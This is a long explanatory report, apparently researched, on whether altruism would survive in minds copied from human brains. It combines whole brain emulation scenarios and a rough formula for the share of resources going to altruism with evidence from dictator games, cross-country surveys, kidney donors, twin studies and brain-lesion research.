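# Whether altruism would carry over to AI minds derived from human brains

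## What brain-derived minds are, and the argument about altruism

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, and a program would then reproduce its workings closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human being, but economists and philosophers have written about the prospect since the 1990s, largely because software is easy to copy. One scan could yield a million workers, and such workers might in time outnumber people and own much of the world's wealth.

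The copies' motives would then matter a great deal. People vary in how much they give up for strangers, from a lot to nothing. If copies inherited that variation, part of the far future's wealth would go to helping others, without anyone having to design a kind machine. The argument depends on claims about psychology, engineering and economics, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

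### How a brain would become a program

The person whose brain is scanned is the original, and every emulation that descends from the scan is a copy. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives an engineering roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and reports complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The route to an emulation has five stages.

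1. Technicians preserve the brain after death, fixing it chemically so that its microscopic structure holds. Ideally they have also recorded its activity during life, because structure alone leaves open much of how the cells behave.
2. They cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Participants at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap thought a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would do. Images of a whole human brain at ten nanometres would fill two zettabytes or more (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).
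3. Software reconstructs the network. It lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons meet, sorts the cells into types and estimates quantities such as the strength of each connection.
4. A computer stores the state of every element and updates it from moment to moment by local rules.
5. The program gets a body, either a robot or a virtual one in a virtual world, so that it has something to sense and something to move.

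Engineers copying a brain this way don't need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does. Engineers could likewise carry over a person's generosity without any theory of generosity, but they could then check whether it had carried over only by watching how the copy behaves.

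"Emulation" is a stronger word than "simulation". A brain in state *x(t)* at time *t* that receives signals *I* moves to state *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and its outward behaviour is *O(t) = g(x(t))*. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a second system with rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if *F* also equals *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom in practice allow an emulation to drift away from its original, as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

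Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The same problem applies to generosity. Even a diary that recorded every donation its writer ever made might be a poor guide to whether the writer would give up computing time so that a stranger's copy could go on running, because no diarist has faced that choice. A system that works by the same internal causes as the writer gives some reason to expect the same answer, and much more reason than a good mimic does.

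Even an emulation may not reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual emulation, which resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. A generic emulation might be capable of kindness, but it would not be a copy of any particular kind person. An individual emulation could be somewhat less kind than the person it was copied from, since it only has to resemble that person's brain more than any other.

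### Partial copies, and AI with no brain behind it

A partial copy reproduces some features of a person, or of the human brain in general, but not a whole brain. The diary model is one example. Others would copy only the brain's coarse organisation, or run on hardware that imitates neurons. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think such systems might arrive well before fine-grained emulations.

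In the main thought experiment, a company in 2080 builds "Emma" from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and many of her starting parameters are averages across all of them. She begins as an incoherent jumble and becomes a working mind only after the equivalent of several million years of trial-and-error adjustment. From then on, whenever she makes a choice the engineers dislike, they erase her memory and adjust her parameters. Emma is derived from human brains but isn't a copy of any person. If she cares about strangers, it will be because her makers gave her that concern or chose not to remove it.

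AI not modelled on any brain is even further from being a copy of a human mind. In 1994, Hanson had in mind AI that programmers would write from scratch. Today the more likely candidates are successors to large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. Because people wrote that text, these systems pick up something human, and the line between them and partial copies is blurry. But they are not copied from a particular person, and no scan gives them that person's dispositions.

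### What software can do that people cannot

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, tries to forecast an entire economy of emulations. He calls all the copies of one original a clan. Clan members share every memory up to the moment of copying and diverge from there. A copy could run at a thousand times human speed, or at a thousandth of it to save money, since the cost of hardware rises roughly in line with speed. Its operator could also pause it and store its state as a backup. Hanson reckons emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so a hardware accident need erase only a few minutes of memory.

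Copying also has less obvious uses. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines someone who wonders whether meditation is worthwhile and has a copy practise it for several years to find out. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a harsher arrangement in which an employer saves a worker at their freshest, runs a new copy for every short task, and deletes each copy when its task is done. The employer could also put copies of a saved worker through staged situations until satisfied of their loyalties, then staff a whole organisation from that one file, replacing each copy before experience could change it.

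So the values of a few individuals could matter vastly more than they do now. A generous person today has only one lifetime of earnings to give away, but a person whose brain is copied, whether generous or mean, might have a billion copies at work. Resets could also keep a population's values from changing. Karnofsky describes a virtual community whose software returns everyone to an earlier state if, say, a different religion becomes dominant. That is one route to lock-in, where nobody can change the values or institutions that govern the future anymore.

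### Four kinds of altruism

Altruism is willingness to make sacrifices for another's benefit, wherever that willingness came from. Even if evolution gave people warm feelings because those feelings once helped their genes to spread, someone who acts on them today is still making a sacrifice for somebody else. How the future's resources are used depends more on who people are willing to make sacrifices for than on the origin of that willingness.

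- Altruism toward kin is what a parent shows a child. A copy's closest relatives would be the rest of its clan.
- Altruism toward those who repay covers favours done in the expectation of favours returned, possibly much later.
- Altruism toward one's group takes in a nation, a faith or a firm, including members whom one will never meet.
- Impartial altruism extends to strangers and does not depend on kinship, group or repayment.

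Outward behaviour often doesn't reveal the motive behind it. In the central case in Shulman's paper, a copy agrees to be deleted so that another copy can carry on the work. She may love her fellow copies as family. She may be a soldier, and Shulman suggests that a soldier ready to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her life's projects. She may want the most good done and believe that her replacement will do more of it. Or she may see no sacrifice, because she considers deletion no worse than forgetting last night's party. Shulman calls a group of copies with this readiness a superorganism. Its members could all be willing to die for one another but give nothing to anyone outside the group.

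### The argument and its weak points

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. People differ in altruism, and some have a good deal of the impartial kind.
2. Copies keep their originals' values.
3. Copies come to control a large part of all resources.
4. So some of the future's resources will serve altruistic ends.

Any of the three premises could be false while the other two are true. For example, people might vary greatly in how kind they are to family and friends, while most of their apparent kindness to strangers is meant to improve their reputation. Perfect copies of these people who owned everything would then behave the same way and give strangers almost nothing.

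Even if people are very generous and copies do run the economy, the copying could be imperfect. Hanson expected early models to go mad or attempt suicide if they got details wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion. A smaller error might leave a copy competent but less concerned for others, and an employer who hired it to do contract law might never notice. A copy could also start out faithful and change later, through experience or because somebody adjusts it, as Emma's makers did.

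The premise about resources depends partly on timing. Hanson's scenario assumes that designing a mind is harder than copying one. Bradley and Saad acknowledge that fine-grained emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, and meanwhile other kinds of AI are advancing quickly. If those systems take the jobs first, generous copies may have little left to earn. The premise also depends on ownership. In Hanson's account, copying pushes wages down toward subsistence, and a large part of a copy's pay could go to servicing the loan that funded its creation. People who never uploaded could live comfortably on the returns. Copies might therefore make up most of the workforce but control little wealth, at least at first, though Hanson expects the non-uploaders' share of total wealth to shrink over time.

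The inference also has gaps. It requires that the people whose copies prosper include some altruists, and Hanson thought a small number of unusual people might supply most of the copies. It also requires the altruists among them to spend resources on others that they could have used to stay in business. Finally, the conclusion is only that "some" resources would go to others, which would be true even if the share were a billionth. A defender could concede nearly every objection above and keep the conclusion as worded, which is a good reason to ask for a number instead.

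### Where the question came from

The economist Hanson's essay, dated 8 March 1994 and published that year in the magazine *Extropy*, already contains the central tension. Copying passes values from "parent" to "child" far more reliably than upbringing does, which also gives Darwinian selection a fast new way to act on those values. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of an Oxford workshop in May 2007 that deliberately left ethics and economics aside. Carl Shulman discussed selection on values in an Oxford seminar on 27 January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), and his paper on superorganisms is dated the same year. Christiano (2013) made altruism central in *Why might the future be good?*, a post of 27 February 2013 on the blog Rational Altruist. He expects altruistic values to gain influence because selection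 favours patience, meaning a readiness to give later outcomes nearly the same weight as earlier ones. He was writing about the future in general, but emulation is relevant because his reasoning works best where each generation can pass its values on intact, which biological parents cannot do.

### The number to estimate

The quantity worth estimating is the altruistic share, the fraction of all resources that goes to impartially altruistic ends. For the part that passes through copies, a rough formula is

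share = *c* × *p* × *r* × *k* × *g*

where *c* is the fraction of all resources that copies control, *p* the fraction of people who are strongly impartial altruists, and *r* the fraction of those whose altruism survives copying and whatever comes after. The factor *k* corrects for altruists being more or less common among the copies than among people, and richer or poorer than other copies; it equals 1 if they are typical. Finally, *g* is the fraction of their resources that altruists give away. Every input in the table is invented, purely to show how the formula behaves.

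| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, resources that copies control | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| *p*, strong altruists among people | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| *r*, altruism that survives | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| *k*, relative weight of altruists | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| *g*, fraction they give | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Altruistic share through copies | 0.002% | 2% | 43% |

Each input changes by at most a factor of fifteen between the low and high columns, but the result changes by a factor of more than twenty thousand. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since all five guesses would rarely be wrong in the same direction, but a single figure without a range would be of very little use. The formula also crudely sorts people into altruists and everyone else, when most people probably give a little.

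Filling in the formula with something better than invention means answering seven questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much do people differ in impartial altruism? (*p*)
2. Would an exact copy of a brain keep its owner's altruism? (*r*)
3. If the copy is only partial, what gets lost? (*r* again)
4. Whose brains would be the ones to be scanned and copied? (*k*)
5. How would the values of copies change afterwards? (*r*)
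6. Would altruists gain or lose influence over the long run? (*k*)
7. How much would copies control, and how much of it would the altruists among them give away? (*c* and *g*)

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a favourable answer to the next. For example, every copy could be accurate in every detail but come from someone who was not altruistic.

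## How much altruism varies among people

To estimate *p*, the fraction of people who are strongly impartial altruists, researchers need to measure impartial altruism, but none of their methods isolates it. Economists watch people divide money in a laboratory, or ask them what they would give away. Psychologists vary how close the recipient is to the giver, and a few have tested people who had already done something unusual for a stranger, such as donating a kidney. All these methods reveal large differences between people, but they are much worse for estimating how many would make a real sacrifice for a stranger if nobody ever found out.

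### Dividing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the "dictator", a sum of money, say $10. The dictator can give any part of it to a second player, who has no say. The two are normally strangers who stay anonymous to each other, so the dictator can expect nothing back. Someone who cares only about money keeps all of it.

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred of these experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. Most of the rest gave less than half.

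People who give exactly half are probably following a rule about how to share a windfall fairly. With so little money at stake, a dictator who valued a stranger's dollar as much as her own would have no particular reason to prefer an even split to any other. The 5% who give everything are more likely to be impartial altruists, though giving away $10 in a laboratory is weak evidence that someone would give away $10,000 outside it.

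Some experimenters multiply the gift, so that a dollar from the dictator becomes two dollars for the stranger. Anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should give more in this version. In the standard form of the game, doubling the value of each gift raises average giving by about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Some dictators could be giving more while others give less, because those who only want to end up level with the stranger can now do so with a smaller gift.

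Giving also depends heavily on the set-up. In Engel's data, dictators who had earned the money gave about 17 percentage points less than those who had been given it, and recipients whom the experimenter described as deserving got about 13 points more. Students gave about 12 points less than other adults, so research that relies largely on students may understate how much the public would give. (These figures include later corrections to 286 standard errors and ten means in the dataset. Most of Engel's results held after the corrections.) Features of this kind account for about half of the variation in average giving between experiments, but they don't explain why two people playing the same game in the same room give different amounts.

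### Giving in order to look generous

A dictator may give because she wants the stranger to have the money, or because she doesn't want to seem mean. Zhang and Ortmann reran Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. Dictators give significantly less when the rules also let them take money from the stranger. The stranger needs the money just as much under those rules, but keeping everything is no longer the meanest thing a dictator can do, so it probably feels more respectable.

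Experimenters have also let dictators in a $10 game leave with $9 without the other player ever learning that there was a game. About a third accept. This is an odd choice both for an altruist, who would stay and share, and for an egoist, who would stay and keep the full $10. Those who leave pay a dollar to avoid either giving or disappointing someone.

Anything from a small part to half of laboratory giving could depend on being seen, because the evidence on anonymity is mixed. When economists in the 1990s ran the dictator game double-blind, so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. In the pooled experiments, however, double-blind rules change giving by less than one percentage point when other features of the design are held constant, while designs that let dictators conceal what they did reduce it by about seven points. The 1990s comparisons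 changed only the anonymity, so they isolate its effect better, but they came from few laboratories. The pooled estimate covers many more people, who also differed in ways the regression may not account for.

### A survey of 76 countries

People who play laboratory games are rarely a representative sample of humanity. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used a better sample of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population. They answered questions added to the 2012 Gallup World Poll, two of which measured altruism. One asked how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or an equivalent sum scaled to local incomes. The other asked how willing they were, on an 11-point scale, to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. Falk and colleagues had picked these two questions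 from a longer list because the answers best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

Only 12.3% of the variation in altruism was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, though some of that is noise, because people don't always answer a question the same way twice. Falk and colleagues report that answers to questions like theirs typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 when the same people answer again. Correcting for that much noise raises the between-country share to 20–25%. Most of the world's range of altruism, as far as this survey captures it, would still be found within a single country.

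Age, sex and education explain very little of the rest. Country, age, sex and self-rated skill at mathematics together account for about 13% of the variation, hardly more than country alone. Sex has been studied the most. In *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020) pooled the raw data of 15,016 dictators from 53 studies and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men. That gap is 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely individuals spread around their average) and accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people.

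The survey may not measure impartial altruism well. "Good causes" may include the respondent's own church or village school, and donating imaginary euros costs nothing. Countries that scored high on altruism also tended to score high on returning favours (a correlation of 0.71), so part of the altruism score may reflect a general habit of decency toward people one deals with. Across the 35 countries with both measures, the altruism score had a correlation of only 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance, with answers to a question in another large poll, the World Values Survey, about how important it is to do something for the good of society.

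### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

Psychologists have an instrument that separates kindness to friends from kindness to people further away. In a social discounting task, the participant imagines a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest at number 1 to a bare acquaintance at number 100. They then choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for the person at some position *N*. The point where they switch shows how much they would give up for that person. Generosity falls as *N* rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, and researchers usually describe the fall with a hyperbola:

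*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount the participant would forgo for person *N*, *V* is roughly the amount they would forgo for someone at zero distance, and *k* determines how steeply their generosity falls with distance. This *k* is unrelated to the *k* in the formula for the altruistic share. The two participants below are invented, and *V* is $75 for both.

| Position on the list | Steep discounter (*k* = 0.05) | Shallow discounter (*k* = 0.01) |
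|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71 | $74 |
| 10 | $50 | $68 |
| 50 | $21 | $50 |
| 100 | $13 | $38 |

These two people would treat a best friend almost identically, but one gives three times as much as the other to the acquaintance at number 100. Devotion to family and friends is therefore a poor guide to *p*. Even number 100 is someone the participant has met, so the list leaves out strangers.

Similarly, in the dictator game, when experimenters in the late 1990s let dictators see whom they were paired with and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of the dictators gave away more than half. An emulation with a large clan could fill all 100 places on its list with copies of the same original. If it were also a steep discounter, it would then give very little to anyone outside the clan.

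### Organ donors and effective altruists

Averages are a poor guide to the most generous people. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of people who had already made sacrifices to help others. Those in the first group had donated an organ to a stranger, nearly always a kidney. Those in the second were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to find the donations that do the most good, often for people in distant countries. The researchers compared both groups with members of the public who belonged to neither.

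| | People | Income given away in a year (average) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 119 | 15.6% | 18.0 |
| Organ donors | 65 | 10.5% | 9.7 |
| Comparison group | 176 | 3.7% | 5.4 |

Both altruistic groups also reported more than twice as much volunteering as the comparison group, and the kidney donors gave more of their money too. This is evidence that the donors' altruism extends beyond a single donation, which someone might make on impulse or to be admired.

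Law and colleagues' tasks come closer to testing impartiality than the ordinary dictator game does. In their social discounting task, participants chose between a smaller reward for themselves and a larger one for another person at various social distances. Effective altruists and organ donors were both more generous than the comparison group, and the organ donors were the most generous. When participants split money between effective and ineffective charities, both altruist groups picked the effective one more often. The effective altruists gave the most impartial answers on a questionnaire about whether closeness should matter when deciding whom to help. But the groups overlapped considerably. Group membership accounted for between 10% and 18.5% of the variation in the behavioural tasks, so many people in the comparison group must have outscored many of the altruists.

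Different traits seem to underlie the two groups' generosity. Organ donors reported more concern for people in distress than the comparison group, which fits earlier brain-imaging work on how they respond to others' suffering. Effective altruists scored no higher than the comparison group on any measure of empathy and were worse at naming the emotion in a written statement, but they did better on several tests of reasoning. This complicates the idea that altruism is a single trait that people have more or less of. An error in copying a brain might damage the person's empathy and leave their reasoning intact, or the reverse.

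These samples can't show how common such people are. Law and colleagues recruited effective altruists through the movement's own channels, such as its online forum and the philosopher Peter Singer's social media account. Of the 206 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 87 for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address. The donors came from a network that one university laboratory maintains. People who give more money may also be more willing to answer a survey about altruism, and participants themselves reported how much of their income they gave away.

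Reputation could also play a part, since a community that admires large donations rewards its members for making them. But outsiders seem less impressed, and Law and colleagues cite research in which people disapprove of those who help distant strangers at the expense of family and friends. Anyone who mainly wanted to be liked could find easier ways than donating a kidney or a sixth of their income.

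Organ donation provides a rough count of people who make large sacrifices for strangers. Only a few hundred of the more than 250 million adults in the United States give a kidney to a stranger each year, or roughly one in a hundred thousand over a decade. Donors have to be healthy, able to take time off work and aware that they can donate to a stranger, so the number of people willing to make a comparable sacrifice must be larger, though no one knows by how much.

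### Psychopathy

People at the other end of the range have little concern for anyone. Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, often along with impulsive or criminal behaviour. Estimates of how many adults have psychopathy depend on how it is measured. The figure is roughly 1% when trained raters use the checklist that most specialists treat as the standard, and 4% or 5% in studies that also accept questionnaires. People have psychopathic traits in varying degrees, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the cutoffs used.

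In Law and colleagues' study, organ donors scored lower than the comparison group on a questionnaire for psychopathic traits, which suggests that psychopathy and extreme altruism lie in opposite directions on at least one dimension. But psychopathy can't be the only reason people give nothing in the dictator game, because far more people do so than could be psychopaths. Most of them presumably love their children and help their friends. The altruistic share is zero for both a psychopath and a devoted parent who gives strangers nothing. The two would differ in how much they harmed others, which the formula doesn't measure.

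### How far to trust a single score

A low correlation between repeated measurements matters most for extreme scores. Suppose scores on a test of altruism correlate at 0.55 with scores on a retest, in the middle of the range that Falk and colleagues give, and a woman scores exactly at the cut-off for the top 1%, which is 2.33 SD above the average. If she takes the test again, her expected score is 0.55 × 2.33, or about 1.3 SD above the average, only at the edge of the top 10%. Part of her first score was luck or a good mood. Anyone who picked the most generous people by a single test would therefore get a group that was less generous than it had seemed. A second test a few months later would still not show whether she will be generous in forty years.

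Scores agree to some degree with how people say they behave. In the survey of 76 countries, people with stronger social preferences (altruism, trust and a readiness to return favours) were more likely to say that they donated money, volunteered and helped strangers. They were also more likely to say that they helped friends and relatives, so the scores reflect several kinds of altruism at once. But the same people supplied both the scores and the accounts of their conduct, so the two could agree because people who like to appear generous exaggerated in both.

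Law and colleagues started instead with people who had made real sacrifices and found that they were also more generous in the laboratory, a result that is harder to explain as boasting. Within the groups, though, behaviour in the laboratory did not always match behaviour in ordinary life. Effective altruists who reasoned better tended to choose more effective charities in the task but to give away a smaller share of their income, so good choices between charities are an unreliable sign of how much somebody will give.

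### The top 1% as a yardstick

Later calculations need a definition of a strong impartial altruist, even a crude one. For illustration, this report assumes that impartial altruism follows a bell curve and counts the top 1% of people, those more than 2.33 standard deviations (SD) above the average, as strong impartial altruists. Nobody has found a natural break at that point. The definition is also relative, so in a population with little altruism, someone could be in the top 1% without being very altruistic.

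A small difference in a group's average altruism can greatly change how many strong altruists it contains. In the survey by Falk and colleagues, people in the United States, Canada and Australia scored 0.26 SD above the world average for altruism, and people in Eastern Europe scored 0.22 SD below it. If individuals vary equally widely in both regions, 1.9% of the first population would meet the threshold for strong altruism, compared with 0.5% of the second. A process that slightly shifted the average could therefore raise or lower the number of strong altruists several-fold.

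Real data depart from the bell curve in several ways, and the dictator game shows some of them. The figures that Bilén and colleagues report imply an SD of about 25 percentage points, and Engel's average is 28% of the money. A bell curve with those two values makes predictions that turn out badly wrong:

| | Bell curve | Dictators in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 13% | 36% |
| Give everything | 0.2% | 5% |

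The "give nothing" row counts everyone the curve puts at zero or below. A dictator below zero would prefer to take money from the stranger, which the ordinary game doesn't allow. One of the statistical models Engel fitted assumes that such people exist. Another treats the decision to give anything as separate from the decision about how much to give. If that model is more accurate, a large group of people may not give to strangers at all, and a single smooth curve misdescribes them.

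Donations outside the laboratory fit no better. The comparison group of Law and colleagues gave an average of 3.7% of income, with an SD of 5.4 percentage points, so on a bell curve the cut-off for the top 1% would be 3.7 + 2.33 × 5.4, or about 16% of income. The average effective altruist falls just short of that and the average organ donor falls far short, although each donor had given away part of their body, so whether someone counts as a strong altruist depends on which sacrifice one measures. The bell curve would also have a quarter of the comparison group giving less than nothing, so the true distribution must have a long tail of large givers. If it were exponential, a simple curve with such a tail, 3.6% of people would lie more than 2.33 SD above the average instead of 1%.

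The yardstick also leaves out most of the money donated. If 1% of people gave away 16% of their income, and everyone had the same income, that 1% would supply only about 4% of all donations in a population that gave as much as the comparison group. The rest would come from people who give moderately. The yardstick excludes all of their gifts, even though some go to strangers rather than to causes close to home.

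The middle column of the earlier illustration used an invented value of 10% for *p*. If *p* is 1% and the other inputs are unchanged, the altruistic share that passes through copies falls from 2% to 0.2%. If *p* is 3.6%, the value from the exponential curve, that share is about 0.7%.

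## Whether an exact copy of a brain would keep its owner's altruism

An emulation that reproduces the working of a generous woman's brain will be generous too, almost by definition. Generosity is a disposition to act in certain ways, such as giving money to a stranger who needs it when she has some to spare, and a program that behaves as she would in every situation has the same disposition. In the notation used earlier, a copy with the same state *x*, update rule *f* and output rule *g* will respond to the same signals *I* with the same gift. This is true whether or not the copy feels anything as it gives, though that question matters for other reasons.

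An exact copy would also keep its owner's less admirable motives. If she gives only when people are watching, so will the copy. But the copy can behave differently even with the same disposition, because if it starts work in a data centre, in debt for its own creation, it receives signals that she never did.

The claim depends on the copy being exact, which is doubtful because no practical emulation would reproduce everything in a brain. Engineers would have to choose which details to leave out. Since they could build the copy without understanding how altruism works, they might leave out something it depends on and not notice.

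### What a scan copies that genes don't

Behaviour geneticists estimate how far genes account for differences between people by comparing two kinds of twins. As *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* explains, identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, while both kinds usually share a home. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, genes are the likely reason. A rough estimate of heritability, the fraction of the variation that genes account for, is

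heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

David Cesarini and colleagues had twins play a trust game, in which a player sends money to someone who may return some of it or none. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports that the American twins' decisions had a correlation of 0.13 for identical pairs and 0.07 for fraternal ones. Doubling the difference gives a rough heritability estimate of 12%, close to the published estimate of 10%. The estimate for Swedish twins was 20%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 38%.

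Other researchers have found both weaker and stronger genetic influences. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found virtually no genetic influence on trust among 1,012 twins. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, put the heritability of general trust at 57% among more than 7,000 British teenagers. Trust differs from altruism, since a person may send money because she expects to get it back. Ando and Kawamoto (2021), in *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*, asked 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins about their altruism toward family, friends and strangers. Genes accounted for 51% of the variation and a shared upbringing for none, though the study relied on people's own reports of how they behave.

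These figures don't limit how much altruism a copy could keep, because an exact copy would be as generous as its original even if the heritability of altruism were zero. The American identical twins had the same genes but a correlation of only 0.13, so most of the variation came from experiences that one twin had and the other didn't, or from chance on the day. Experience affects later behaviour by changing the brain, and a good enough scan would record those changes along with the effects of genes. If a woman became generous because of a year spent working in a hospice, her copy would have that generosity too, although she couldn't pass it on through her genes.

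The original's own consistency limits how closely a copy can match it. People's answers about altruism correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their own earlier answers, so even a flawless copy should agree with its original only about that well. If *q* is the correlation between the true generosity of copies and of their originals, and the test has a retest correlation of 0.55, their scores will correlate at about 0.55 × *q*. A measured correlation of 0.55 would therefore imply a perfect match (*q* = 1), and 0.44 would imply *q* = 0.8.

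### Brain damage and generosity

Brain injuries show which parts of the brain an emulation must copy accurately to preserve altruism. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. In each round, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip, at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength, for two to ten credits. The credits were worth real money, and went to the participant half the time and otherwise to an anonymous person whom the participant had met only in disguise.

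The patients with prefrontal damage earned about 27% fewer credits for the other person than the healthy participants did, and 24% fewer than the patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did. The groups didn't differ in cognitive ability or general apathy, so neither can easily explain the result. Within this small area, damage near the midline was associated with less help for the other person, while damage further to the side was associated with more help than other brain-damaged patients gave.

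Damage to this area has also affected moral judgement. Lockwood and colleagues cite earlier studies, most of them very small, in which patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person for a greater good and judged harmful intentions abnormally. But the patients were answering hypothetical questions, which may draw on different parts of the prefrontal cortex than real choices do.

Frontotemporal dementia damages the brain gradually. Doctors diagnose its behavioural form partly by an early loss of sympathy or empathy, while memory often holds up fairly well at first. A patient may remember that his wife is ill and when her appointment is, yet seem not to care. The disease also causes apathy and impulsiveness, so it is weaker evidence than the handgrip experiment that concern for others can fail on its own.

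Results for the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, are more puzzling. In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) studied five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that damages one part of the amygdala on both sides and leaves the rest of the brain intact. Each participant divided money with eight people, from the person closest to them to a stranger. They gave less overall than 16 healthy people did, and their generosity fell more steeply with social distance, though four of the five were still willing to help those closest to them. A similar change in a copy would do little harm to its family life but would greatly reduce its altruism toward strangers.

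Yet Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues had earlier found that people with damage to the same part of the amygdala were unusually generous in a trust game (*Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*). In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher suggests that people without this part of the amygdala fall back on simple habits: assuming that others are honest in a trust game, and keeping the money when dividing it unless the recipient is very close to them. That fits both results, but he proposed it after seeing them, and very few people have the condition.

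### Scans of kidney donors and psychopaths

In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who hadn't. The donors' right amygdala tended to be larger and, Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* reports, responded more strongly to frightened faces. The donors were also relatively better at recognising fear. Earlier researchers had reported a smaller and less responsive amygdala in psychopathy, so extreme altruists and psychopaths seemed to lie at opposite ends of one scale.

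The psychopathy half of that account now looks doubtful. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, pooled 25 brain-imaging studies and found more amygdala activity in psychopathy, where most specialists expected less. Their method required whole-brain analyses, so they excluded 68 studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, which they list as a main limitation. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, another pooled analysis, did find reduced activity in the right amygdala. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* found no link between psychopathy and the amygdala among students and people in long-term relationships, whereas the studies that had found one mostly tested prisoners.

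Engineers therefore couldn't check a copy's altruism by measuring its amygdala, and no other brain region is an obvious alternative. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review that includes 32 imaging studies, describes a network spread over much of the brain. It includes parts that seem to be used for valuing outcomes for other people and parts used for working out what they are thinking.

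### Drugs, hormones and the oxytocin problem

Drugs can change behaviour within hours, while the brain's wiring stays almost the same. If a drug makes someone more generous, generosity depends partly on something a map of the wiring doesn't contain.

The result of the most famous experiment of this kind did not replicate in a larger study. In 2005 a team in Zurich gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and attachment, before they played a trust game. Of the 29 who received oxytocin, 13 sent the other player everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who received a placebo. In 2020 a team that included one of the original researchers published a repeat with 677 participants and found no overall effect. It is also unclear how much of the spray reaches the brain.

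There is better reason to suspect that serotonin and dopamine affect altruism. These are neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. In an experiment published in 2015, healthy volunteers could give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On a placebo, they paid more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made volunteers pay more in both cases. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger. As with oxytocin, these results need to be repeated in large studies before anyone relies on the size of the effects. But drugs clearly can change social behaviour, as alcohol does.

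### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers usually make one from electron microscope images, which show the shapes of cells very well but little of their chemistry. The table draws on the gaps that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

| What the copy needs | What a wiring map shows of it |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Nearly everything, once people have corrected the tracing errors |
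| How strong each connection is | A rough guide, from the number or size of the contacts |
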